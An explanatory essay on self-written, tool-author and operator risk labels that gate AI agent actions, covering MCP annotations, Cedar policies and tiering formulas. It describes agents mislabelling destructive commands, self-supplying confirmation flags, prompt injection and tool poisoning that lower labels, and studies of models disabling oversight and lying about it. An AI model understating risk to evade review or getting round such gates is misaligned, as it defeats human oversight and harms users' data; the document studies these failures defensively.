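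A model can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* using ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model imitates the responses of real tools. They collected 934 records of agents working on tasks that could go wrong, for instance by exposing private data or losing money. A language model picked out the records that contained a risky action. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and filtered the rest by hand, which left 328 records. They used these to build three tests for nine models.

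| Test | What the model had to do | Average pass rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Judge a short, general description of the situation and the action | 99.3% | 98.5–99.7% |
| Identification | Judge the full record, with the user's request, tool calls and responses | 78.2% | 60.4–88.4% |
| Execution | Continue the task from a point before the risky action | 13.3% | 4.9–25.6% |

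In the knowledge test, a model might read that a user wanted to free up space on a nearly full disk and that the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. Almost all the models recognised the risk nearly every time. They missed it more often when they had to find the same problem in a detailed record. When they acted as the agent, they usually did something unsafe.

The failures behind the low execution score include minor risks as well as disasters, because a second language model rated the proposed actions from 0 to 3 for safety and only a 3 counted as a pass. The agents were also told only to complete the task. When the researchers added safety guidelines, the average pass rate for the eight models they tested this way rose from 14.0% to 45.3%.

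Of the three tests, the identification test is the most similar to filling in a risk field. If agents labelled their own actions equally well, they would miss about one risky case in five. But in that test the model only has to decide whether a finished record contains a risk, while an agent filling in security_risk is in the middle of a task and has just written the command. The agent might judge the command as well as it judges a finished record, and the field would then catch many actions that the agent would otherwise have carried out. Or its judgement might be as poor as its choice of action. The label's value depends largely on which is true, and Tang and colleagues did not test this.

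The test also didn't measure false alarms, because all 328 records contained a risk. A model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%. This may explain why Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, passed 85.1% of the identification tests, while the much larger GPT-4 passed 60.4%. The small model may have been better at spotting risks, or just more likely to label any record risky. An agent that marked every action HIGH would also do well on this test, but its labels would be useless to a safety gate.

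The models are also old. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the models that agents use now. Tang and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and the gap between recognising risks and acting safely (a rank correlation of −0.06). The correlation covers only nine models, so it is weak evidence about later ones.

The researchers then tried separating the judgement from the action. One component summarised the situation in general terms, to make it more like the knowledge test, on which the models had done well. A verifier, running on the same model as the agent, then read each proposed action and returned a critique if it detected a risk. This raised the average pass rate on the execution test to 69.3%, which was 55.3 percentage points higher than for the plain agent and 24.0 points higher than for the agent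 with safety guidelines (the 24.0 comes from the paper's results table; the text gives 28.2). For most models, helpfulness scores stayed close to those of the agent with guidelines, so the verifier was probably not raising the pass rate by rejecting everything.

This is the best available argument against taking the label from the same output as the action. The verifier used the same model as the agent, so it was no more capable, but it had a separate question to answer and no task to finish. It also needed extra model calls, which a risk field avoids. In the tests with GPT-4o mini, one round of critique brought most of the benefit, which limits the number of extra calls needed.

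Users have also reported wrong labels in practice. theorydelta's *Cline's .clinerules Has No Enforcement* (2026) summarises complaints from Cline's issue tracker. In issue 7572, the model treated "rm -rf ~/" as safe and Cline deleted the user's home directory without asking, even though Cline gives "rm -rf" as an example of a command that commonly requires approval. In issue 8347, Cline automatically approved "kubectl apply", a command that can change the services running on a company's servers.

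These reports show that the flag can fail on an obvious case, but not how often it does, because users file an issue when a command destroys something and nobody counts the commands that the model marked correctly. Theorydelta concludes from such cases that one system cannot reliably both choose an action and judge it. The verifier experiment suggests a narrower conclusion, since the same model judged actions much better when it did so in a separate call.

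### Labels that follow instructions

The OpenHands user guide unintentionally illustrates the second cause. It includes a program that demonstrates the confirmation prompt. To trigger the prompt, the developers needed a high-risk action that would do no harm if approved. They chose a command that prints "hello world" and added to the user's message a request, in capitals, to mark it as high-risk.

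The guide doesn't include the program's output. A correct rating of the command would be LOW, since it prints two words and changes nothing, and the program would then run it without a prompt. For the demonstration to work, the developers needed the model to choose the label the message asked for instead of rating the command itself. Here the instruction came from the user and made the gate stricter. The mechanism would also allow an instruction to lower the label, though a model may be less willing to mark a dangerous command as safe, and the example doesn't test that.

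This weakness would be hard to remove without changing the design, because the security policy that tells the model to treat payroll as high-risk also works by giving the model text that affects the risk label it writes. The model has to follow the policy and disregard a similar sentence in a web page or code comment, which language models cannot do reliably.

A self-written label adds only a small obstacle for an attacker. Someone who can get an agent to run a harmful command has already influenced the output that contains the label, and can ask for a low rating in the same sentence. The attacker may not need to ask for the command at all. If a planted note describes a disk as disposable when it is still needed, an agent that was already going to clean up may delete that disk and honestly rate the deletion as low-risk.

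In the same guide, OpenHands' developers warn that the model can be manipulated and that encoding tricks can hide a dangerous command from it. An attacker who uses encoding doesn't need to say anything about risk. The command can contain encoded text that the computer decodes and runs, and a model that doesn't decode it may treat it as just an odd-looking file operation. The developers recommend adding rule-based analyzers that don't depend on the model's judgement.

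Developers have also tried to make the agent harder to influence. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands places markers around text from a project's files to identify it as untrusted, and that a separate part of the instructions explains how to assess risk. These measures give the model a better chance of recognising a planted instruction. But the markers are also text, and they help only if the model gives them more weight than the text they enclose.

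Instructions from the legitimate user can fail too. Cline users can write project rules in a .clinerules file, which Cline adds to the model's instructions. theorydelta summarises another complaint, in which Cline overwrote the shared copy of a project with a forced update that the rules prohibited. The summary doesn't show how the model had set requires_approval, so this is evidence about written rules in general and only indirectly about the label. Still, an operator can't count on a written instruction to keep labels high, and an attacker may need a planted instruction to work only once.

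### Deliberate understatement

The third possibility is that an agent recognises an action as high-risk but writes "LOW" because it expects the gate to block the action otherwise. This would be worse than the other two causes, because a better-informed or more capable agent would not necessarily write fewer false labels. It might label its actions accurately except in the few cases where a false label mattered to it.

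No published experiment appears to have shown a model lowering a risk field to avoid review. Tang and colleagues did not look for this behaviour, and their results can be explained without it. A model that recognises a risk in a finished record but takes the same risk during a task may not have considered the risk while it was working. They hypothesise that this gap arises partly because developers do most safety training on conversations rather than on tasks with tools. The Cline complaints don't establish a motive either, since a wrong flag looks the same whether the model misjudged the command or deliberately mislabelled it to get it past the user.

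Models have misreported their actions in other settings. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., Apollo Research, 2024) tested models in situations where deceiving their developers or users would help them achieve a goal they had been given. Some models took actions such as switching off a mechanism meant to monitor them. When the researchers questioned OpenAI's o1 afterwards, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers.

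That result makes deliberate understatement conceivable but does not measure it. The researchers had built situations in which the model's goal conflicted with its developers' wishes, and they asked it about actions it had already taken. Agents fill in a risk field routinely, across hundreds of ordinary calls, most of which give them nothing to hide. An agent that lies under questioning could still fill in the field accurately. Low labels could also be a habit in an agent that answers questions honestly, since training that rewards agents for finishing tasks without interruption could produce such a habit without any plan to deceive.

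Researchers could test for intent by giving an agent the same risky tasks twice, telling it in one version that HIGH labels only go into a log and in the other that they stop the action until a person approves. The commands and facts would be identical, so an honest mistake should produce the same labels in both. If the labels were lower only when a HIGH label would stop the work, the agent would be responding to the label's consequence. The researchers could then ask the same model, in a separate session, to rate the recorded actions. If it rated actions HIGH that it had labeled LOW, and had done this mainly when a HIGH label would have stopped it, the LOW labels would be hard to explain as mistakes.

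OpenHands would be convenient for this test because malhotra5's change has the model fill in the field even when no analyzer uses it. Cline's flag would be harder to use because the model can tell from the name requires_approval what "true" will do.

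## Labels the tool's author writes about the tool

A tool's author writes its annotations before any agent starts a task, so neither an agent trying to finish quickly nor an instruction planted in a project's notes can lower the stated risk. But host developers have to decide whether to trust an author they may know only from a download page.

### Why the protocol calls them hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) added tool annotations in its specification of 26 March 2025. A March 2026 post on the protocol's blog recounts the reviewers' arguments over them. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag known to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title, which is only a display name, but he was most concerned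 about annotations that describe how a tool operates.

The difficulty is clearest with readOnlyHint, which lets a host skip the confirmation dialog. If the host's developers trust the hint, the server's author decides whether the user sees the dialog. Otherwise, the host shows the dialog, as it would without any hint.

The Model Context Protocol's designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, requiring clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. The specification makes this trust rule a binding requirement (MUST), but only recommends (SHOULD) that a person always be able to deny a tool call. The protocol's reference page for programmers adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

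The rule depends on which servers count as trusted, and the client decides that too. It can't rely on the name a server gives itself, since the specification warns that two servers may use the same one. A server may also change its list of tools later, so trusting it today means trusting definitions its author hasn't written yet. According to the March post, most clients treat all installed servers as equally trusted. Those clients therefore trust a server's annotations even if the user installed it only to try it out.

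### What hints are still good for

In the same post, the maintainers answer Spahr-Summers by listing ways to use hints that don't require trusting them completely. A host can use hints from a trusted server to decide when to prompt the user. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can base rules on their annotations, because it knows who wrote them. A policy engine (a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call) can compare hints with other signals, so that one false hint doesn't decide the outcome. It might also block tools that reach outside parties once a session has accessed private data.

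When the post appeared, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest example in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. The maintainers attributed the uneven adoption partly to users wanting different things. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, or running the agent in an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, while companies want more annotations than the protocol has.

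The maintainers state explicitly that annotations don't enforce anything. A server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. An operator who needs to guarantee that a tool can't send data out has to use network controls or a sandbox.

They therefore suggested asking whether a proposed field is a hint, which informs a decision, or a contract, which enforces one. A field that is valuable only when it is true is a contract, and it belongs in the authorization layer, the connection between client and server, or the software that runs the tools. A good hint remains useful even when some servers get it wrong.

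The title passes this test easily, because a wrong title only gives the user a bad display name. The existing readOnlyHint does less well. The maintainers say annotations are most commonly used for confirmation prompts, and when a host skips a prompt because of readOnlyHint, the safety of that decision depends entirely on the hint being true. The host is then treating the hint as a contract, though nobody enforces it. The same is true of "risk: low" in the five-line gate.

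### Proposals for new annotations

The March post lists five open proposals for annotations or closely related features. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote one of them, SEP-1913, after running into gaps while using MCP in production. It would mark how sensitive data is and how far to trust it, so that a client could track private or untrusted material through a session. kapil8811 offered early reference code for it in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, with fields for the data's sensitivity, source and destination, and for how severe the outcome of a call could be.

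*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes letting a tool's annotations vary from call to call. Currently, the author of a tool that can both read and delete, such as manage_files, has to mark it as destructive, so users get a confirmation dialog even for calls that only read. Under the proposal, the client would send the server the tool's name and intended arguments before the call, and the server would reply with annotations for that call, such as "read-only, not destructive" for a read.

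This would help honest authors describe more precisely what their tools do. But the refined annotation is still a declared label from the same server, and a server that gives false labels in its list of tools could also give them in the reply. The client would also have to send the arguments before the user had approved anything. If the arguments contained a private document, the server would receive it even if the user then refused the call.

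None of these proposals has reached the standard, so tool authors still have only the four hints from 2025. Model Context Protocol's index of proposals, with entries up to October 2026, lists none of the annotation proposals as accepted or final. The *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, set up a group to review the proposals together and listed four of them as drafts. The group can only make recommendations, and its open questions include whether annotations should be able to change between calls and how they should interact with human approval. Under the *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs a sponsor, a working prototype and the votes of more than half of the core maintainers, and one without a sponsor goes dormant after 180 days.

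### Who asks before a destructive call

An annotation protects a user only if some program acts on it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined source code to find out how often that happens. In MCP, the host can show the user a prompt before it forwards a call. The server can also ask the user about the call through elicitation, which sends a question for the host to relay. Elicitation works only if the host supports it, and the specification doesn't settle whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host can't relay the question.

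The researchers counted a tool as destructive if a call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They then sorted destructive tools into five tiers by what the server does under its default settings.

| Tier | What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no destructive annotation | 70% (43–88) |
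| T1 | Nothing, but the tool is annotated as destructive | 20% (6.1–44) |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model itself can supply | 8.9% (4.4–16) |
| T3 | Asks a person if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% interval: 82 to 95%) are in the first two tiers, which have no server-side confirmation. Yao and colleagues give no intervals for T3 and T4 because the coded tools in those tiers came from only three and five repositories, respectively.

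To get these figures, the researchers took the 200 repositories with the most GitHub stars and 800 others at random from the 17,554 public code repositories in the official MCP registry. A rule-based program extracted 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for example because the name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send". The researchers sampled 366 of the flagged tools. Two language models from different companies classified each one from its code, and a third model settled disagreements. The models classified 269 of the 366 tools as destructive.

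The program missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories where the researchers listed every tool. They added the missed tools to the estimate, so the 90% depends heavily on the 17 repositories that contained them, which is why the intervals for T0 and T1 are so wide. The sum of T0 and T1 is more stable, staying between 87% and 91% when any one of the 17 repositories is left out.

Using models to label the tools seems to be a smaller problem. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and they agreed with the models on the tier for 58 of them. The people were sure whether a tool was destructive in 56 cases, and they agreed with the models in 51 of those. In the other five, the models labelled an action as destructive when the people thought it was reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The estimate therefore probably counts some non-destructive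 tools as destructive.

Many tools that ask a person for confirmation can still run without that person's answer. In the sample, 168 destructive tools use elicitation by default, but 130 of them can still run if the host can't relay the question. Of those, 30 proceed without confirmation and 100 accept confirmation from the model instead. The other 38 refuse to run. Some authors assume that the host has already asked. One server, which controls the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

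Yao and colleagues traced how 41 popular open-source hosts handle an ordinary MCP call by default. The hosts were 25 applications and 16 software development kits, which are libraries for building agents.

| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Hosts |
|---|---|
| The host prompts the user | 7 |
| The host decides from the tool's annotations | 1 |
| A language model classifies the call | 1 |
| No approval step | 32 |

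The last row covers 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 development kits, and it includes both Cline and OpenHands. Cline's inclusion doesn't contradict the approval flag described earlier, because that flag applies to terminal commands.

On 39 of the 41 hosts, marking a tool such as delete_volume as destructive changed nothing, because the hint doesn't affect whether those hosts prompt. The exceptions are Codex CLI, which decides from annotations, and Qwen Code, which uses the classifier. The read-only hint has slightly more influence, because VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only.

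Yao and colleagues used AI coding agents to do the tracing. An agent from another company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each. The researchers also ran seven hosts against a test server, and the outcomes matched the tracing except for one host's support for elicitation. These findings cover only default settings. Twelve of the 16 development kits offer an approval option or a place to insert a check before each call, but the study doesn't show how many developers use it.

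### A confirmation the model can give itself

Most T2 tools look safer than they are. They have an extra argument, such as "confirm", and the server rejects any call that omits it, with a message that "confirm" must be set to true. The tool's author presumably expects the model to ask the user before repeating the call. But the model can set the argument without asking, and the server receives the same request either way, so the argument, like OpenHands' risk field, records only what the model wrote.

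Yao and colleagues tested this with a small server that stored notes. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete a particular one. The listing tool returned the titles, followed by an injected instruction to delete a second note. The researchers ran each combination of four styles of injected text, four development kits and five low-cost models five times, for a total of 400 runs in each of three set-ups.

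| Set-up | Attempts to delete the second note | Successful deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool annotated as destructive, no flag | 180 | 180 |
| Flag required, injected text doesn't mention it | 169 | 127 |
| Flag required, injected text mentions it | 175 | 172 |

The annotation did not stop any attempts. In the middle row, the models set the flag themselves in 127 of 169 attempts (75%), although the injected text had not named it. They could learn about it from the tool's definition and the server's refusal. The flag stopped about a quarter of those attempts, but an attacker who knew its name could remove nearly all of that protection by naming it in the injected text.

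The models differed widely. Qwen3.7-Flash set the unmentioned flag in 51 of 52 attempts and Mistral Small in 17 of 35. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never tried to delete the second note in any set-up. But when it deleted the note the user had asked about, it set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server requested it and without consulting the user. Nothing went wrong in those runs because the user wanted that note gone, but a log of them would show 135 confirmations that no person had given.

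The test used cheap models and a toy server, so the 75% figure may not hold for the strongest agents. A more careful model might refuse the injected instruction, as DeepSeek's did, but the server still couldn't check whether a "true" came from a person.

### What a pessimistic default would change

Yao and colleagues then combined the two halves of the study by pairing each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and checking whether their default settings would require a person to approve the call. For the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs require no approval, after weighting the tools to represent the registry. This is close to the share of applications with no approval step (16 of 25, or 64%), because servers rarely add one when the host has none.

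They also calculated what three changes would do if everyone adopted them. The last column covers tools that the extraction program flagged but the coders judged not destructive, so it gives an idea of how many prompts would be unnecessary.

| Rule, for the 25 applications | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Non-destructive pairs where the user is asked |
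|---|---|---|---|
| Present defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is annotated as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying questions to the user achieves little because most destructive tools never send any. Making every server refuse would block most destructive calls, including those the user had just approved in the host's prompt, because the server can't see that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare to servers that they obtain human approval, so that a server would refuse only when nobody had asked the user.

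The third rule applies the specification's pessimistic defaults, so a host skips the prompt only for tools annotated as read-only or non-destructive. The unapproved share falls from 60.7% to 5.4%, even though tool authors have changed nothing. Most destructive tools have no annotation, and under present defaults a missing annotation usually has the same effect as one that declares the tool safe. Under the pessimistic rule, a destructive call can skip the prompt only if the author has annotated the tool falsely.

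The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that are labeled read-only or non-destructive and whose servers ask for no effective confirmation. This share is probably too low, because it covers only tools that the extraction program flagged. Adding the ones it missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. A host could reduce the share by skipping the confirmation prompt only for tools labeled read-only. The host would then prompt for tools correctly labeled as making changes but wrongly labeled non-destructive, though it would also prompt for more harmless tools.

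For the non-destructive tools, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt rises from 32.5% to 82.6%, because harmless tools lack annotations too and the rule treats them the same as dangerous ones. A host that prompted for every tool, regardless of annotations, would prompt on 100% of the non-destructive pairs and let through none of the destructive ones. Compared with that host, believing the safe annotations on these tools spares users about one unnecessary prompt in six and lets through about one destructive pair in nineteen.

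That comparison is unfavorable to the annotations because the program had flagged these tools for looking dangerous. It provides little evidence about plainly harmless tools, such as a calendar search, where a correct read-only hint could prevent many more prompts. The percentages also count pairs of tools and hosts rather than actual calls, so a tool that nobody uses counts as much as one that runs a thousand times a day. They also don't show whether people read the prompts they approve.

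The present unapproved share for applications also depends on which hosts are included. It fell from 60.7% to 47.5% when Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor. They had to rely on documentation for these seven.

The 5.4% also calls for caution because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that servers are honest. The calculation has the host believe a safe annotation from any server, although the protocol forbids this for servers the client doesn't trust. The second is that authors would keep annotating tools as they do today. Authors now gain almost nothing by calling a destructive tool safe, because almost no host acts on the destructive hint. If every host adopted the pessimistic rule, a safe annotation would become the usual way to spare users a prompt. Many authors would then add correct read-only hints to harmless tools, which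 would lower the 82.6%. Others would be tempted to label doubtful tools safe, which would raise the 5.4%.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

Authors' mistakes are easier to measure in the written descriptions that models read than in the four hints. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for tools from 2,214 Python servers. They counted a mismatch if a tool did something other than what its name, inputs and description claimed, or had effects that its author hadn't disclosed.

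DCIChecker checks a tool's description against its code in two stages. It first collects the description, the function that runs when a model calls the tool, and any helper functions up to three steps away. It also picks out sensitive operations, such as sending data over a network. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the code twice, first to judge whether they are consistent and then to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, the model receives both lines of reasoning in a third prompt and makes a decision.

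The double question matters because the model's answer depends on the wording. On 400 real examples that the researchers checked by hand, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the mismatches. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it reported had no mismatch. With the third prompt as a tie-breaker, DCIChecker found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of the tools it reported had one.

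DCIChecker marked 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) as mismatched, and 775 servers (35%) had at least one such tool. The 19,200 tools include some with no usable description to compare. Among tools with a usable description, the rate was 11.2%.

Even that rate may be too low. The hand-checked sample contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had marked as mismatched and 200 that it had passed, although it passed far more tools than it marked. The researchers found five mismatches among the 200 it had passed. If the same proportion holds for all 15,123 tools it passed, DCIChecker missed nearly 400 mismatches, the true rate is about 13%, and it finds about 83% of mismatches across the full set of tools rather than 97%. Five cases are too few for a precise correction, but they show that the reported mismatch rate is too low.

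Most mismatches do not hide a danger. In the largest group, 35.4% of mismatches, the descriptions list features that the code lacks. An agent that relies on such a tool will probably fail at its task without damaging anything. Undisclosed side effects account for 24.8% of mismatches, or roughly 2.5% of all tools. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was supposed to save generated code to a file but also changed the file's permissions.

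The worst example for a risk gate is a tool for placing orders on a financial exchange, from the group whose descriptions overpromise. Its description said that the user would have to approve each order before it went through, but the code submitted the order directly. An agent that read the description could reasonably have rated the call as low-risk, since the tool appeared to include its own confirmation step.

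Shi and colleagues did not examine the hints, so their rates don't show how many tools are falsely marked as read-only. A developer could describe a tool badly and still set its hints correctly. But the same people write the description and the hints, usually at the same time, and MCP has no built-in way to check either against the code.

### Careless and malicious authors

Neither Yao and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tried to establish how many tool authors meant to mislead, but much of what they found looks like carelessness. In Shi and colleagues' data, 8.3% of the servers account for 60% of the mismatches, and tools on the same server tend to have the same kind of fault. The researchers suggest that developers repeat mistakes across tools through shared templates and habits. One tool was described as a weather forecast but contained the code for a currency converter, which is hard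 to explain as an attack. Another 11.3% of tools had no description, possibly because their authors didn't realise that a widely used library builds the description from comments in the code.

Hints can spread in the same way. Trofimov and Novikov caution that a hint's presence is weak evidence that anyone chose its value. In their census, 39.9% of MCP tools have the same combination of the four hints.

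Careless authors have no reason to resist correction. Pessimistic defaults cover any hints they forget, and a registry could run a program like DCIChecker before it publishes a server. Shi and colleagues recommend that developers update descriptions whenever they change the code, and that marketplaces reject clear mismatches between the two. Because careless authors aren't trying to get past the gate, their error rate in a sample is a fair guide to their error rate elsewhere.

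A malicious author can get around the pessimistic default by setting readOnlyHint to true, and a host that relies on this annotation skips the prompt. The author can also write instructions into the tool's description to steer the model that reads it, which is known as tool poisoning. For example, the author could instruct the agent to treat every call to the tool as low-risk. The agent's label would then match the tool's annotation, and a gate that compared them would detect no problem, even though both came from the same person.

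Checking the code also helps less against such an author. Many servers run on their owner's machines, where users can't see whether the running program matches the published one. An author can pass a review with an honest version and change the tool afterwards. A low error rate across thousands of servers is little reassurance, since an attacker only needs the user to install one.

The protocol's trust rule is meant for this second kind of author. A company that accepts annotations only from its own servers has largely excluded strangers who lie, but its own developers also copy templates and forget to update descriptions. If one of them copied the hints from list_volumes when adding delete_volume, a trusted server would list delete_volume as read-only.

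## Labels the operator writes about the deployment

A company that trusts only its own servers still depends on what its staff write about them. Besides annotating tools, staff decide what context to send with each request, which environment an agent works in, and how risky the agent is as a whole. The people who write these labels often don't bear the consequences of understating the risks. For example, a product team may fill in the form that determines how much testing the risk department requires, and customers may lose their data if the answers are wrong.

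### Context fields in a policy engine

Many organisations keep their access rules in a policy engine, which evaluates them whenever an application sends a request. In the open-source engine Cedar, a request has four parts: a principal (whoever wants to act), an action, a resource and a context record. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine compares the request with the organisation's policies and returns Allow or Deny.

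The application builds this request and supplies the data about people and resources that the policies refer to. The operator's developers therefore decide whether a field like context.risk comes from the cloud provider's records, a settings file or the agent's own output, and Cedar receives the same field in each case.

Developers using Cedar can write a schema that lists the expected fields and their types, such as text for "risk". By default, it is "entirely up to the application" to send requests that fit the schema. Cedar's optional checking tools would catch a missing or numeric risk field, but they would accept "low" as the risk of a production volume.

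Here is how the five-line gate might look in Cedar, with a refusal in place of the question to a person:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"deleteVolume", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"deleteVolume", resource)
when { context.risk == "high" };
```

If the application doesn't validate its requests, Cedar's rules give these results:

| Risk field in the context | Result of the forbid policy | Verdict |
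|---|---|---|
| "high" | Applies | Deny |
| "low" | Does not apply | Allow |
| "severe" | Does not apply | Allow |
| Missing | Error, so Cedar skips the policy | Allow |

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, but here the first policy permits every deletion. Cedar's designers chose to skip policies with errors because otherwise one faulty policy could block every request. Cedar's response lists the errors, so an application can refuse the action if there are any. Developers could also permit deletion only when context.risk is "low", which would stop the last two requests but not a request falsely labeled "low".

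Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026) define a standard format for messages between enforcement points and decision points in *Authorization API 1.0*. They note that many authorization systems are stateless and expect the enforcement point to send every relevant attribute. They argue that the decision point must trust these values because the enforcement point is responsible for carrying out the decision anyway.

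This is a good argument about dishonest enforcement points, which could ignore a refusal even if the decision point had perfect information. It doesn't cover an honest enforcement point that forwards a false label from an agent or a settings file. That enforcement point would have enforced a refusal, but the false label keeps the decision point from issuing one.

Some attributes can carry proof of who issued them. The *Envoy Primer* for Open Policy Agent, another policy engine, gives an example rule that takes the user's role from a signed token and verifies the signature, but takes a first name directly from the request. An operator could also use signed tokens for facts about an agent. The signature would show who issued a fact, which helps only if the issuer checked that the fact was true.

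### Environment tags

Operators often tag resources with an environment name, such as "production" or "staging" (a copy of the live system for testing releases). One of Cedar's example policies forbids anyone but the owner from viewing photos tagged "Private". An operator could similarly forbid agents from deleting any volume tagged "production".

That rule fails open, because it doesn't apply to a production volume that nobody has tagged. A rule that permits deletion only for volumes tagged "test" would protect untagged volumes, but it would still rely on every "test" tag being correct. A "test" tag can become false without anyone editing it, for example when a customer who was shown a prototype starts using it for real orders.

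A tag also doesn't show what an agent can reach from its environment. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that an agent with read-only credentials in an isolated test environment presents a different risk from the same product with production credentials. An agent that runs in staging but holds a production password can damage production, so the operator needs to check its credentials as well as its tag.

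The environment's name can affect whether an agent is tested, as well as how its individual actions are classified. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that agents pass a set of behavioural tests before running in any environment above development. An operator could avoid those tests by labelling a live environment "development". The paper also classifies writes to a staging database as reversible, which is reasonable if the team can rebuild the database but would be wrong if the staging system emailed real customers whenever a record changed.

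### How a registration form changes the tier

Banks keep inventories of their predictive models and assign each one a risk tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj extend this practice to agents with a score:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

- **I (impact)** is the greatest harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, and one that writes directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10.
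- **A (autonomy)** runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.
- **T (tools)** adds up weights for the tools in the agent's declared toolset, up to a maximum of 20. Each tool that reads internal data adds 0.5, and each one that reads from an external service adds 1. A reversible write tool adds 2.5 and an irreversible one adds 5.

The maximum score is 38. Agents with at least 28.5 points are in Tier 1, the riskiest, and those below 15.2 are in Tier 3. A Tier 1 agent has to pass prompt-injection tests and tests of extreme tool arguments, and its operator has to collect at least 500 samples of its reasoning. A Tier 3 agent needs only a check on the distribution of its outputs.

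The "capital reporter" agent in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated inventory has an impact score of 10, an autonomy score of 4 and a tool score of 12.5. Its total of 29.0 puts it in Tier 1. Suppose its tool score comes from two irreversible write tools and one reversible one. The table shows how false answers would change its tier.

| Registration (illustration) | I × A | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
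| Accurate | 40 | 12.5 | 29.0 | 1 |
| Omits the reversible write tool | 40 | 10.0 | 28.0 | 2 |
| Calls one irreversible write reversible | 40 | 10.0 | 28.0 | 2 |
| Claims that a person reviews the action logs daily (A = 3) | 30 | 12.5 | 23.0 | 2 |
| Claims that a person approves every action (A = 1) | 10 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 3 |

Omitting one tool changes this agent's tier because its score is only half a point above the cut-off. The same omission would not change the tier of an agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 5, which has 30 points before its tools are counted. Overstating supervision has a larger effect. At an impact of 10, each step on the autonomy scale changes the score by 6 points, while an irreversible tool adds only 2.

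Narayanan and Nagaraj capped the tool score so that an agent with many harmless tools would not end up in a high tier. A document indexer in their inventory has 60 read-only tools and stays in Tier 3. But the cap also limits how far an accurate tool list can make up for a false answer elsewhere. For example, an agent with four wire-transfer tools and no human review would score 14.0 if its operator declared an impact of 2, which would also place it in Tier 3. The formula doesn't compare the declared impact with the tools. The chief risk officer, who must countersign the impact score, might notice the mismatch.

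*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a questionnaire in which the operator scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people it could harm. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest-risk tier, whatever its other scores.

Under this rule, an operator would have to falsify every answer of 3 to lower the tier, which is easier when there is only one. The decision-support system in Liu and colleagues' example has an average score of 1.42 and a single 3, for handling regulated data. If its operator described the data as merely confidential, that 3 would fall to 2 and the system would move to the medium tier.

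People can also choose a low score without any motive to, as Liu and colleagues do in their example of a transaction agent. They define these agents as capable of executing financial or commercial actions, and the questionnaire gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Yet they give the example agent a 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems, which places it in the medium tier. They had nothing to gain from understating the risk of a hypothetical agent, and they acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

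### Comparing the registration with other records

In a working draft from September 2026, Hsu and colleagues propose a registration profile, which other people can check, for each agent that a financial institution deploys. It states how autonomously the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take, and which controls limit it. The profile sorts actions into twelve classes.

| Class | Action | Reversibility, according to Hsu and colleagues |
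|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Not applicable |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Fully reversible |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Fully reversible |
| A5 | Write internally, such as case notes | Reversible |
| A6 | Submit or commit internally, such as merging code | Semi-reversible |
| A7 | Communicate externally | Hard to reverse |
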